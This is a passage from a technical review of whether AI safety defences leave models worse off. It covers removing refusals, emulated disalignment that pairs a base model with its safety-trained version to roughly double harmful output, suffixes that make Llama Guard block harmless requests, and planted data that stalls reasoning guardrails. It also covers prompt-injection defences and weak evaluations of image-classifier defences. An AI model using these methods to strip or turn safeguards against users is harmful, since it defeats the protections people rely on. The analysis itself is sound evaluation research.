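Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is among the easiest kinds to neutralise, but none of the six versions was trained that way. The example refusals were always combined with safe and rewritten text, where they helped. The test also used only 50 requests. At a refusal rate near one half, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so only large differences between versions are informative.

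### Safe behaviour that is still there

A model can also stop refusing without anyone intending it. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that developers had trained further for reasoning, medicine or finance. Two of the reasoning models, based on Llama and Qwen, gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one benchmark.

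Li and colleagues then disabled the parts of these models that were most specific to reasoning. This made harmful answers noticeably rarer, while disabling random parts made little difference. Adding demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt also helped, and on a second benchmark it cut harmful answers from 29% to 1% in both models. The researchers concluded that training for reasoning had masked the models' safe behaviour without erasing it.

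Disabling parts of the model may have reduced harmful answers only by making the model worse at reasoning. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a repair method based on the same idea. It trains the model to process harmful requests more like the version with disabled parts does, and to leave its other processing unchanged. On the first benchmark, harmful answers fell to 0% or 1% in four reasoning models, and their accuracy on mathematics fell by at most two points. Some of the safe behaviour may be newly learned, because the repair includes training on harmful requests, but so little training would probably not have worked so well if the models had had nothing to build on.

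A model that has stopped refusing may therefore retain some of what it learned in safety training. This can make it safer than it was before the training, even when it refuses just as rarely.

### Easier to remove is not the same as more harmful

Most of these experiments count refusals, but a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless or harmless answer. If r is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses after the attack, and u is the share of its other answers that are actually harmful, then

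harm rate = (1 − r) · u.

After refusal was removed, the Llama 2 model with latent adversarial training answered 83.1% of harmful requests, and the one with ordinary safety training answered 79.6%. Abbas and colleagues didn't measure what share of those answers were harmful, and a small difference in that share could cancel or reverse the gap. For example, if 48% of the first model's answers and 50% of the second's were harmful, both would give harmful answers to about 40% of the requests.

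*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the part of a model that produces harmful text is distinct from the part that refuses, and that safety training makes the harmful part more compact. In some models, disabling the harmful part kept harmful output low even after the researchers also removed refusal, but in others, removing refusal also removed this protection. Safety training can therefore affect what a model is able to produce as well as whether it refuses, and an attack on refusal alone may not undo both effects.

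Comparing latent adversarial training with ordinary safety training can't show whether either is worse than no safety training. That requires comparing them with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A base model is only a rough substitute, because it is worse at following instructions. Some base models also refuse requests. The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* discusses refusals by Gemma 2 base models and suggests that they result from Google's filtering of the training text. Where the baseline refuses almost nothing, as with OLMo, an edited model has little room to refuse less, so it could be more harmful only if the content of its answers were more harmful.

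Nguyen and colleagues did test base models, using prompts designed to get around refusals. On one set of prompts, attacks succeeded against the Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models 65.5%, 72.1% and 33.3% of the time. The highest rates after any of the three kinds of safety training were 34.3%, 31.0% and 7.4%, respectively. Every trained model also did better than its base model on a second set. These attacks changed only the prompts, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still do better than the base models after someone edited refusal out of them.

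Another common measurement can be mistaken for a fallback gap. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides software for comparing what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. In tests on Llama 3 models, dangerous capabilities once safeguards were removed increased with model size, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release a large model's weights. But larger models would be more capable even without safety training, so the increase doesn't show that the training made them more dangerous.

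### When the unaligned parent is also available

In one case, researchers obtained more harm than the baseline, the model before safety training, could produce. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a safety-trained model together with its baseline and obtained about twice the baseline's harmfulness.

The result depends on having both models because the difference between them shows what safety training changed, and an attacker can exploit it by pushing the model in the opposite direction. Neither model alone shows this difference directly, though an attacker with only the safety-trained model can still try to remove its refusals.

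The risk therefore depends on which models the developer releases. If the developer publishes only the parent, which has no safety training, an attacker can produce harm at some rate H_0. If the developer also publishes the safety-trained version, the attacker can reach about 2·H_0 in tests like these. Monotonicity fails, even though the new model is safer for everyone who uses it normally. If the developer publishes only the safety-trained version, this attack isn't available, but other ways of removing refusal still are.

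Once the parent model is public, the developer can't easily take it back, because people will have copied it. Withholding the safety-trained version at that point would prevent attackers from comparing the two, but would leave ordinary users with only the unsafe model. The best time to decide what to release is therefore before the parent is public. Keeping the parent private also hinders safety research. Labunets and Nguyen and colleagues relied on public base models, and without a baseline, outside researchers can't measure whether a safety mechanism has left a model worse off.

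## Defences that make successful attacks easier to find

A defence can also make a model less safe while the defence is switched on, by giving attackers more inputs that succeed or making those inputs easier to find. Researchers have measured this most directly in image classifiers, where they can attack the same classifier with and without the defence and compare the number of mistakes.

### Robust accuracy and test-time defences

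An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers commonly limit the change to 8 steps out of 255 on each colour value. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the most damaging change within the limit. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they run an attack and measure the share of images still labelled correctly. A better attack might lower that share, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

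Adversarial training produces a static model, which treats every image the same way. A test-time defence adds computation for each image, either to clean the image or to adjust the model's internal values. The proof that a pure filter can't leave a model worse off doesn't cover these defences, because they change what the classifier works with.

Croce and colleagues retested nine defences in 2022, all of this kind. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with and without each defence.

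| What the defence does | Static model alone | With the defence | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes image features through a stabilising equation | 53.9% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Alters the image to counter a possible attack | 63.0% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Cleans the image using a detector of attacks | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Restores structure that attacks tend to disturb | 59.4% | 58.4% | 407× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
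| Repairs the image using a second network | 7.7% | 12.6% | 4× |
| Corrects the model's activations layer by layer (smaller attacks) | 0.0% | 5.6% | 59× |
| Cleans the image by solving a side task | 0.0% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 0.0% | 33.7% | 176× |

Of the five static models that were already robust, four lost accuracy and the fifth did not improve. The four weak ones all improved, but only the last improved much. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later measured almost the same figure for that last defence, 33.5%.

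A defence meant to clean images can cause mistakes by altering them. An image that has survived an attack often sits close to the boundary between two labels, and a further change can push it across. Croce and colleagues suggest that this happens with the defence in the second row. An attacker who knows about the defence only needs an image that the defence will push across the boundary, even if that image wouldn't fool the classifier on its own.

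### How a weak test hides a loss

SODEF, the defence in the first row, had a published robust accuracy of 57.76%, about four points above the 53.69% of its static model. In part of the original test, the developers used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to alter images to fool the static model, then gave those images to the defended model.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails. Because the static model was already robust, AutoAttack failed on more than half of the images, and the defended model received those images unaltered. They were easy to label, so the test could hardly have recorded an accuracy much below that of the static model, however bad the defence was. AutoAttack also doesn't try to make the model more confident in a mistake once it has caused one, so some of the successful images were probably only just over the decision boundary, where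 a small adjustment could restore the correct label.

Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging version of every image, including those that had not fooled the static model. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% with the old procedure and 52.2% with the new one. The static model alone scored 53.9%. With a larger static model, SODEF's accuracy fell from the published 71.28% to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the larger model scored alone.

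Lee and Kim attacked SODEF directly, calculating exactly how each change to an image affected the whole defence's output, which the original test had approximated numerically. SODEF's accuracy fell to 49.28%, widening the loss to 4.4 points.

In general, if R_D and R_0 are the true robust accuracies with and without the defence, and s_D and s_0 are the amounts by which the tests overstate them, then

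recorded difference = (R_D − R_0) + (s_D − s_0).

Researchers have spent years refining attacks on static models, so s_0 is usually small. A new defence with many steps or random elements is harder to attack well, so s_D can be large. For SODEF it was at least 57.76 − 49.28 = 8.5 points, enough to make a loss of 4.4 points look like a gain of 4.1. A recorded loss is more trustworthy than a recorded gain, because a better attack on the defended model can only make the loss bigger.

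The same thing happened with the defence that uses an attack detector. Its robust accuracy was 56.0% on images prepared against the static model, about 12 points higher than under a direct attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, the static model scored 23.3%, while the defended model scored 32.3% on the first test and 18.2% on the second.

### Whether losses of one or two points are real

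With 1,000 images, a loss of 5.5 points is probably not chance. Even if the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 10 points. The smaller losses are less certain. For SODEF's loss of 1.7 points, the interval depends on how often only one of the two models is right about an image, which the published totals don't show. If that happens on 5% of images, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.1 points, but if it happens on 15%, the interval runs from −0.7 to 4.1 and the loss could be chance.

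The evidence that SODEF lowers robust accuracy is convincing mainly because other groups found the same effect. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) reports that SODEF reduced the robust accuracy of a different CIFAR-10 model from 59.53% to 57.23%, and that of a CIFAR-100 model from 31.08% to 30.56%.

They also tested the defence that raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer, and recorded losses of 0.8 and 1.0 points. Croce and colleagues had argued that this defence can't change the classifier's decisions, apart from rare numerical errors, and had found no difference. Gaps of about a point can therefore arise from details of the test or implementation, so a single gap of that size is weak evidence.

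This applies to two of the four losses in the table. The defence that alters the image to counter an attack lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on one static model, but made no difference on a second and raised accuracy by 0.2 points on a third. The 1.0-point loss in the fourth row came from a test in which the attacker could alter a whole batch of images, including those the defence used for comparison. The batches were also smaller than in the original work, which may have weakened the defence. Losses of this size don't establish harm, but they are a reason against using 407 times the computation.

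A fixed change to the model can do better than these defences. Singh and colleagues' own method adjusts the classifier's last layer once to keep the features that are hardest to attack. It raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points on the CIFAR-10 model and 0.2 points on the CIFAR-100 model, without adding computation per image.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Many newer defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These defences add noise to an incoming image and then remove it, which is meant to remove the attack too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes how the robust accuracy of one such defence, DiffPure, fell as tests improved, from an original figure of 70.64% to about 46% in tests by two later groups. Another group found 16.8% after controlling the randomness.

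Their own experiments help to explain the drop. The cleaning moved attacked images further from the originals. Much of the apparent protection came from the random noise, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which change will do the most damage. With the noise fixed, the cleaning shrank differences between similar images to about a quarter of their size, which gave a real but smaller benefit. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step method both fell to 0.0% under a newer attack, which changes broad patterns in an image instead of fine detail. That attack uses a different limit on the size of the change, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

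Weak tests of defences are still common. *FPT-Noise* (2025) and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) present defences for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. Both test against attackers who know the model but not the defence. Such attackers exist, but testing against them is unlikely to reveal images that fool only the defended model.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, found an implausibly good result for another CLIP defence. Across 13 image collections, the defended model was right on 80.9% of attacked images but only 60.2% of untouched ones. They traced this to the attack, which pushed each image away from its correct label in a direction the defence could detect and reverse. An attack designed for the defence cut its average accuracy on six of the collections from 76.67% to 7.21%. An earlier defence fell from 16.46% to 1.28% under an attack adapted to it.

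Even 1.28% is slightly above the accuracy of undefended CLIP, which is close to zero under attack. A model that already fails almost every time has little room to get worse, so these retests show that the benefits were exaggerated but provide little evidence about harm. The best evidence of harm still comes from the 2022 and 2023 comparisons, which started with robust models.

An attack designed for a defence isn't always the best one. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones, which were prepared against the undefended language model, in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack. The fixed attacks did better in the other eight. A fair comparison therefore needs both kinds of attack.

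### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. This is right if the image still shows the same thing. But changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a classifier that has learned to ignore small changes may still answer "3".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish these two kinds of mistake. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns image x into a picture of something else. If developers train a model to ignore every change up to some size ε, and

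ε > ε*(x),

then training rewards the wrong answer for at least one altered version of x.

Choosing a smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because numerical distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Noise scattered over a whole photograph can be as large by this measure as a change that replaces a bird with a pineapple. An ε small enough to exclude the pineapple also leaves the model unprotected against some of the noise that doesn't change what a person sees in the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

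They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An automated method moved each digit towards the most similar example of a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. The table covers only images for which people's answers had changed, and shows how often each classifier agreed with the new answer. The limits are fractions of the full range from black to white.

| Change to the image | Undefended classifier | Five defended classifiers |
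|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

Every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one in all three tests. Some of the changes were larger than a particular defence was built to handle, so not every result counts as a successful attack on that defence. The samples were also small. With the 0.3 limit, only 21 of 100 automatically altered images changed people's answers. In a further experiment, models trained to ignore larger changes made more of these mistakes, which strengthens the case that the training caused the difference.

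Even a mathematical guarantee didn't prevent the problem. One classifier was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 altered images, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, the match fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the right label would never change within the limit.

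Whether this counts as a failure of monotonicity depends on which attacks the harm rate includes. When an attacker exploits an undefended classifier's sensitivity, the classifier usually fails almost every time. If the attacker may use either kind of change, the undefended model's worst case is already about as bad as it can be, so the defence can't make it worse. But an attacker who wants a real change to go unnoticed, such as an altered digit on a cheque, has a better chance against the defended classifier.

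It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary photographs. The MNIST changes were about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues studied much larger changes to photographs in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023). They gradually turned a picture of a goose into what people would call a dog, while the classifier kept labelling it a goose with high confidence. This worked on both normally and adversarially trained versions of one model. Adversarial training made that model ignore more changes, but had the opposite effect on a model with a different architecture.

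The trade-off may also be partly avoidable. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training on both kinds of altered image at once gave relatively high robustness to both. It also found that the automated method mislabelled some images. This problem doesn't affect the comparison above, which used people's labels.

### The claimed safety paradox

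Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Paradox* that language models face a similar trade-off, in which learning to recognise harmful content creates a new weakness. Across 30 open models, accuracy at judging harm correlated at 0.80 with the success of an attack that exploits that judgement. They conclude that better safety training makes models more vulnerable.

The correlation alone can't support that conclusion, because a larger, newer model is likely to be better both at judging harm and at carrying out complicated requests that a small model would fail to follow. In Hoang and colleagues' data, the models with poor judgement and almost no successful attacks were mostly old or small, such as the Llama 2 family, while the models with good judgement and many successful attacks were recent. Hoang and colleagues didn't adjust the correlation for model size or release date.

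Such an adjustment could make a large difference. If a measure of general capability correlated at 0.9 with both judgement and attack success, the correlation left after allowing for it would be

(0.80 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ −0.05,

which is practically nothing. If capability correlated at 0.8 with each, about 0.44 would remain. Nobody has published the actual values for these 30 models.

Hoang and colleagues also ran an experiment that largely avoids this problem. They trained four models further, either rewarding correct judgements of harm or giving random rewards to make those judgements worse. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

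| Model | Judgement accuracy | Attack success | After training for better judgement | After training for worse judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.6% | 52.3% | judgement +0.5, attack +4.8 | judgement −1.2, attack −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.5% | 82.8% | judgement +0.5, attack +1.8 | judgement −3.2, attack −1.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 74.3% | 19.6% | judgement +7.2, attack +11.6 | judgement −3.7, attack −1.5 |
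| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 81.1% | judgement +2.5, attack +9.2 | judgement −8.4, attack −56.7 |

All eight changes are in the direction Hoang and colleagues predicted, which is reasonable evidence that judgement has some causal effect on this attack. The size of the effect is much less clear. A gain of 0.5 points in judgement is about three of the 596 test requests, and with 520 attack attempts per model, each of the changes in the two Qwen models could be due to chance. None of the other three models had a fall as large as Llama's. Judgement also explains little of the difference between models before the extra training. The two Qwen models judged harm almost equally well, but the attack succeeded 30 points more often on one than on the other. Falcon had better judgement than both and was much harder to attack.

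Hoang and colleagues' own theory leaves room for safety training to reduce the risk. It gives the attack's success rate B as

log(B / (1 − B)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log J,

where p is the model's underlying chance of giving a harmful reply. J measures its judgement, as the rate at which it flags harmful replies divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. If p stays fixed, better judgement does make the attack more successful. But safety training is also meant to lower p, which has the opposite effect.

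Suppose p is 2% and J is 10, so the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If safety training doubles J to 20 and lowers p to 0.5%, the success rate falls to about 9%. If p falls only to 1.5%, the success rate rises to about 23%. The attack becomes more successful only if J grows by a larger factor than the odds of a harmful reply shrink. The theory therefore doesn't show that safety training as a whole must increase the risk.

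The experiment couldn't settle this, because the extra training targeted judgement and left p nearly unchanged in most cases. The exception was the Llama model trained for worse judgement, where harmful replies to plain requests fell from 2.9% to 1.2%. According to the equation, that drop would account for about a third of the fall in the log-odds of a successful attack, so even the most striking result in the table may not be due to judgement alone.

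Some safety-trained models also resist the attack. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models to recall and weigh safety rules while reasoning. On the 20-billion-parameter version, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with reasoning off and 0.2% of the time with the most reasoning. But reasoning raised the attack's success on Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5% to 95.2%, and made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time at every setting. The kind of safety training seems to matter more than how well a model can recognise harm.

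Hoang and colleagues also didn't compare these models with versions that had no safety training. Without any attack, such a version might answer most harmful requests, whereas the four models in the experiment answered at most 2.9% of them before the extra training. An attack success rate of 80% or 90% is a serious weakness, but it could be no higher than the rate at which a version without safety training answers harmful requests.

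## New targets for attackers and damage to other protections

A defence can do its job well and still leave people worse off, either by adding a component that attackers can turn against legitimate users or by weakening the model's protection against another risk. Whether the damage remains once the defence is switched off depends mainly on whether it comes from a separate component or from changes to the model's weights.

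### Provoking false alarms

Most research on filters concerns the harmful requests they miss. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* measured the opposite error, blocking harmless requests, which an attacker can exploit to stop someone else from using a chatbot. Many programs insert a user's question into a fixed template before sending it. An attacker who can alter that template, for example through a software flaw, can add a short text that makes the filter reject whatever the user asks.

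The study tested three generations of Llama Guard, an openly available filter from Meta. When the attacker knew the filter's weights, adding 30 to 40 characters to the end of harmless requests made Llama Guard 3 block 97% to 99% of them. Averaged over seven test settings, the attack succeeded more often against each new generation, rising from 76% for the first to about 90% for the second and 93% for the third.

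The attack still succeeded 85% of the time against Llama Guard 3 when the attacker had no access to the weights. It succeeded much less often against chatbots that rely on their own trained refusals, with rates of 53% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for GPT-4o. Text prepared against Llama Guard 3 blocked 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2 but under 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

The attacker must be able to rewrite a user's requests, and someone with that access could also disrupt a model with no filter by garbling them. The study doesn't include that baseline. The filter probably makes the attack harder to notice, because the user sees an ordinary safety refusal and may not suspect tampering. The problem is also hard to fix within the filter. Two existing protections against manipulated text made the attack less successful, but with either in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests in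 normal use and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

The study suggested that models which reason about a request are harder to fool with meaningless text. Reasoning has since become a target too. *From Shield to Target* (2026) tested guardrails that use a language model to think through each check, and found that attackers could plant data that kept the guardrail reasoning for a very long time. In tests on complete agents, including ones that browse the web and write code, delays grew by up to 148 times. If one check in a hundred took 148 times as much computing as usual, the guardrail's total workload would be

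0.99 + 0.01 × 148 ≈ 2.5

times its normal level.

As with an outage of Mistral's moderation service, the consequences depend on whether unchecked requests go through. If they do, the attacker has switched the guardrail off. If they don't, the service slows down or stops for everyone. A developer who adds a slow guardrail therefore has to choose which failure to risk, and didn't face that choice without the guardrail.

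### Trigger words and second questions

False alarms also happen without an attacker. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defences against prompt injection react to features that merely resemble an attack. Its abstract reports two figures that its detailed results do not support as stated: a rise of up to 50% in false refusals from a single trigger word, and a drop of up to 40% in accuracy outside the topics the defences were trained on.

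The first figure comes from external filters. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each filter blocked. The last two columns use the same 113 prompts, with and without words common in attacks.

| Filter | Standard harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
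| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The "50%" is Lakera Guard's rise of 49.4 percentage points between the first two columns. Each prompt in the second column contained three trigger words, and the standard prompts were entirely different prompts. Removing the words lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only about 11 points, so most of the rise must have another cause. The words had their largest effect on ProtectAI v2, at 30 points. That is still a serious fault, because anyone who can put a few such words into a document may be able to get it blocked.

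Li and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. Trigger words had a smaller and less consistent effect on these models. The original Llama 3 model wrongly flagged 8 of the 113 prompts, compared with 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. For Mistral, the figures were 3, 17 and 0. In this test the models had to judge whether a prompt was an attack, which isn't how people normally use them.

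The accuracy results come from three benchmarks of ordinary exam questions. The largest average drop was 18.8 points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ. This is a relative fall of 59%, so the 40% in the abstract matches neither figure. The test also did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for the defended models are the same as those from another experiment, in which each prompt contained two questions. The paper may therefore have reported the effect of adding a second question twice, once as an effect of topic.

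That effect was large. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the original Mistral model failed to give a recognisable answer to the second question 2.3% of the time. This rose to 62.2% with StruQ and 89.6% with SecAlign, although both defended models nearly always answered the first question. Llama 3 with StruQ left 90% of second questions unanswered, but that result is harder to interpret because Llama's prompt format put the second question in the part reserved for data, where StruQ teaches models to ignore instructions. The defence was therefore partly working as intended. For Mistral, both questions were in the same part of the prompt, so its results are better evidence that the training taught the model to ignore whatever comes later.

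### From adversarial training to a loss of privacy

A defence can also make a model more vulnerable to a risk that its designers weren't considering. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed such side effects, mostly in classifiers, and proposed that they come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Its memorisation of a single record i is

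mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it has seen it.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of training data and the size of the model. To predict a side effect, a researcher looks for factors that the defence and the other risk share. If the defence raises a factor and the risk grows with that factor, the risk should increase. If one relationship is positive and the other negative, the risk should decrease.

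One example from Duddu and colleagues links adversarial training to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a hospital, a successful attack reveals that somebody was a patient there. Of the six factors that the defence and the risk share, two predict a higher risk (the model's size and how differently it treats training data and new data) and four predict a lower one. They resolve such conflicts by giving most weight to the factors that attacks exploit directly. Membership inference exploits the difference in treatment, so they correctly predict a higher risk, but somebody who didn't already know the answer might have weighed the factors differently. The framework is more useful for suggesting what to test than for replacing the tests, which their later software, Amulet, is meant to make easier.

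In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on new images | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy on attacked training images | 0% | 96.08% |
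| Accuracy on attacked new images | 0% | 46.61% |
| Best accuracy at guessing membership | 57.43% | 75.67% |

The adversarially trained model still labelled almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but fewer than half of new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the model still labels it correctly. If it does, the image was probably in the training data.

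Half of the images in the test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An attacker who guesses "training image" whenever the model labels the altered version correctly would be right with probability

½ + ½ × (0.9608 − 0.4661) ≈ 74.7%.

This is close to the best result in the table, so the gap in robustness between old and new images accounts for nearly all of the leak.

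Song and colleagues also varied how much of the training was adversarial. The attack's accuracy was 67.2% when they trained on altered versions of half the images, and 72.2% with three-quarters. This steady increase is good evidence that the defence caused the leak. The attacker's advantage, defined as twice the improvement over random guessing, rose from 14.9% under ordinary training to 51.3% under full adversarial training, a factor of about 3.5. On a collection of face photographs, another defence increased it by a factor of 4.5. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold that gave the attacker the best possible result.

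The side effect doesn't always occur. On a collection of clothing images, three defences with mathematical guarantees reduced the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to between 50.6% and 52.7%. The defended models had learned their training data poorly, so they leaked less information about it, but their accuracy on new images also fell, from 92.2% to between 74.3% and 86.3%.

Duddu and colleagues trained a model to predict income without favouring people by race or sex, then tested how well an attacker could reconstruct a person's data from the model's predictions. When the data included ten facts about each person, fairness training also improved privacy, raising the attacker's average error from 0.85 to 0.95. This benefit disappeared with 20 or 30 facts per person. The model's accuracy also fell from 84.4% to 78.0%.

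### Safety, fairness and privacy in language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, looked for similar side effects in language models. Their method, CrossRiskEval, compares a model before and after a defence on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. They tested 14 defended models covering 12 defences, all of which change the model's weights. For each measure, they calculated

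relative change = (risk after − risk before) / (risk before).

If a risk that the defence didn't target rises by a statistically significant amount, they call the interaction a conflict. A significant fall is a synergy, and anything else is neutral. Adding up their published results gives these totals:

| Aim of the defence | Risk measured | Conflicts | Synergies | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
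| Safety | Privacy | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | Fairness | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | Safety | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Conflicts outnumber synergies by 53 to 10. The four largest recorded increases are all exactly 100.0%, so the researchers may have capped larger ones. In one of these cases, a method for unlearning harmful behaviour doubled the gap between a Mistral model's judgements about privacy and people's. It also made the model reveal 52% more real email addresses from a set of company emails.

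The largest improvement was in Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety with human feedback. Its rate of answering direct requests for private information fell by 83%. Teaching a Llama 2 model to say "I don't know" about certain material reduced its errors in recognising stereotypes by 47%.

A defence can also increase privacy leaks that tests of direct requests would miss. Beaver-7B refused far more requests for private information, but leaked 3% more email addresses when prompted to complete them. In a model called Zephyr, a different safety method cut answers to direct requests by 37% but raised leakage by 27%.

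The count of conflicts probably overstates how much is known. Meng and colleagues ran each test five times and checked whether the change was larger than the variation between runs. For several tests they used settings that make a model's answers nearly identical each time, so even a trivial difference can count as significant. One of the ten synergies is a fall of 0.49%. The check also doesn't show whether a result would hold for different questions. Because the changes are relative, a rise from 1% to 2% looks as bad as one from 30% to 60%.

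The baselines are also a problem because some of the fairness defences gave a finished model further training, which can weaken its refusals whatever the training's aim. Separating the effect of the defence from the effect of further training would require a model that had the same amount of training on neutral examples. One comparison comes closer to this. It pairs a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the model can learn from any one record, with a model that, judging by its name, had the same training without the noise. The private model complied with 45% more harmful instructions.

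Meng and colleagues trace these effects to "conflict-entangled neurons", individual units inside the model that raise one risk and lower another. A defence that changes their activity to reduce the first risk may therefore increase the second. In one Mistral model, the researchers found about 458 neurons that influenced fairness, of which 26 had the opposite effect on privacy and 19 on safety.

They then checked whether a defence shifted these neurons in the direction its side effects would suggest. Safety defences did so in four of five models. This is weak support, because if each match were a coin toss, four or more out of five would occur about 19% of the time. A stronger test would be to restore the neurons' original activity in a defended model and see whether the side effect went away.

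### What stays when the defence is off

Each risk needs its own measurement of the fallback gap. Completely removing an external filter leaves no gap for any risk, so the provoked false alarms, long delays and oversensitivity to trigger words it caused all disappear.

A side effect of safety training can remain in the weights after an attacker bypasses the protection. Suppose a baseline model gives unsafe replies to 20% of harmful requests and leaks private data in 4% of tests. Safety training lowers the first rate to 2% but raises the second to 6%. An attacker then finds a prompt that gets past the refusals and brings unsafe replies back to 20%. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model presumably still leaks private data in 6% of tests. A developer who measured only unsafe replies would miss the two-percentage-point increase in leaks and conclude that the model was back where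 it started.

Nobody has reported this measurement for the models above. Meng and colleagues tested them with their defences intact, so their figures apply to a model whose defence has been bypassed with a prompt only if the prompt doesn't itself affect the other risks. If the attacker edits or retrains the model instead, the side effect could shrink, grow or stay the same. The adversarially trained classifiers are a simpler case because they have no refusal to bypass and nothing to switch off. Anyone who can query such a model can exploit the leak for as long as the model is in use.

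Some side effects are easier to reverse than others. Judging by its published name, one of the safety defences that Meng and colleagues tested seems to be a LoRA module. If the module is separate from the original weights, removing it would also remove its side effects. StruQ and SecAlign are harder to undo, because a developer who stops using their prompt format still has a model trained to treat later text as less trustworthy. Restoring the original model requires a copy of the original weights, which someone who downloaded only the defended version may not have.

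Switching off a defence also can't recover information that has already leaked. Duddu and colleagues tested whether explanations, which tell users why a model made a prediction, leak information in this way. Explanations require no change to the model's weights, and a company can stop publishing them at any time. From the explanations, an attacker could tell whether women made up half or a tenth of the people in the training data, with up to 81% accuracy when the model used 15 facts about each person. With 35 facts, the same method did no better than chance.

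Retraining doesn't reliably fix a leak in the weights either. Duddu and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed the records a model had memorised most strongly and trained it again. The new model memorised other records instead, and those became easier to identify than before.

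## How to test that a defence leaves nothing worse behind

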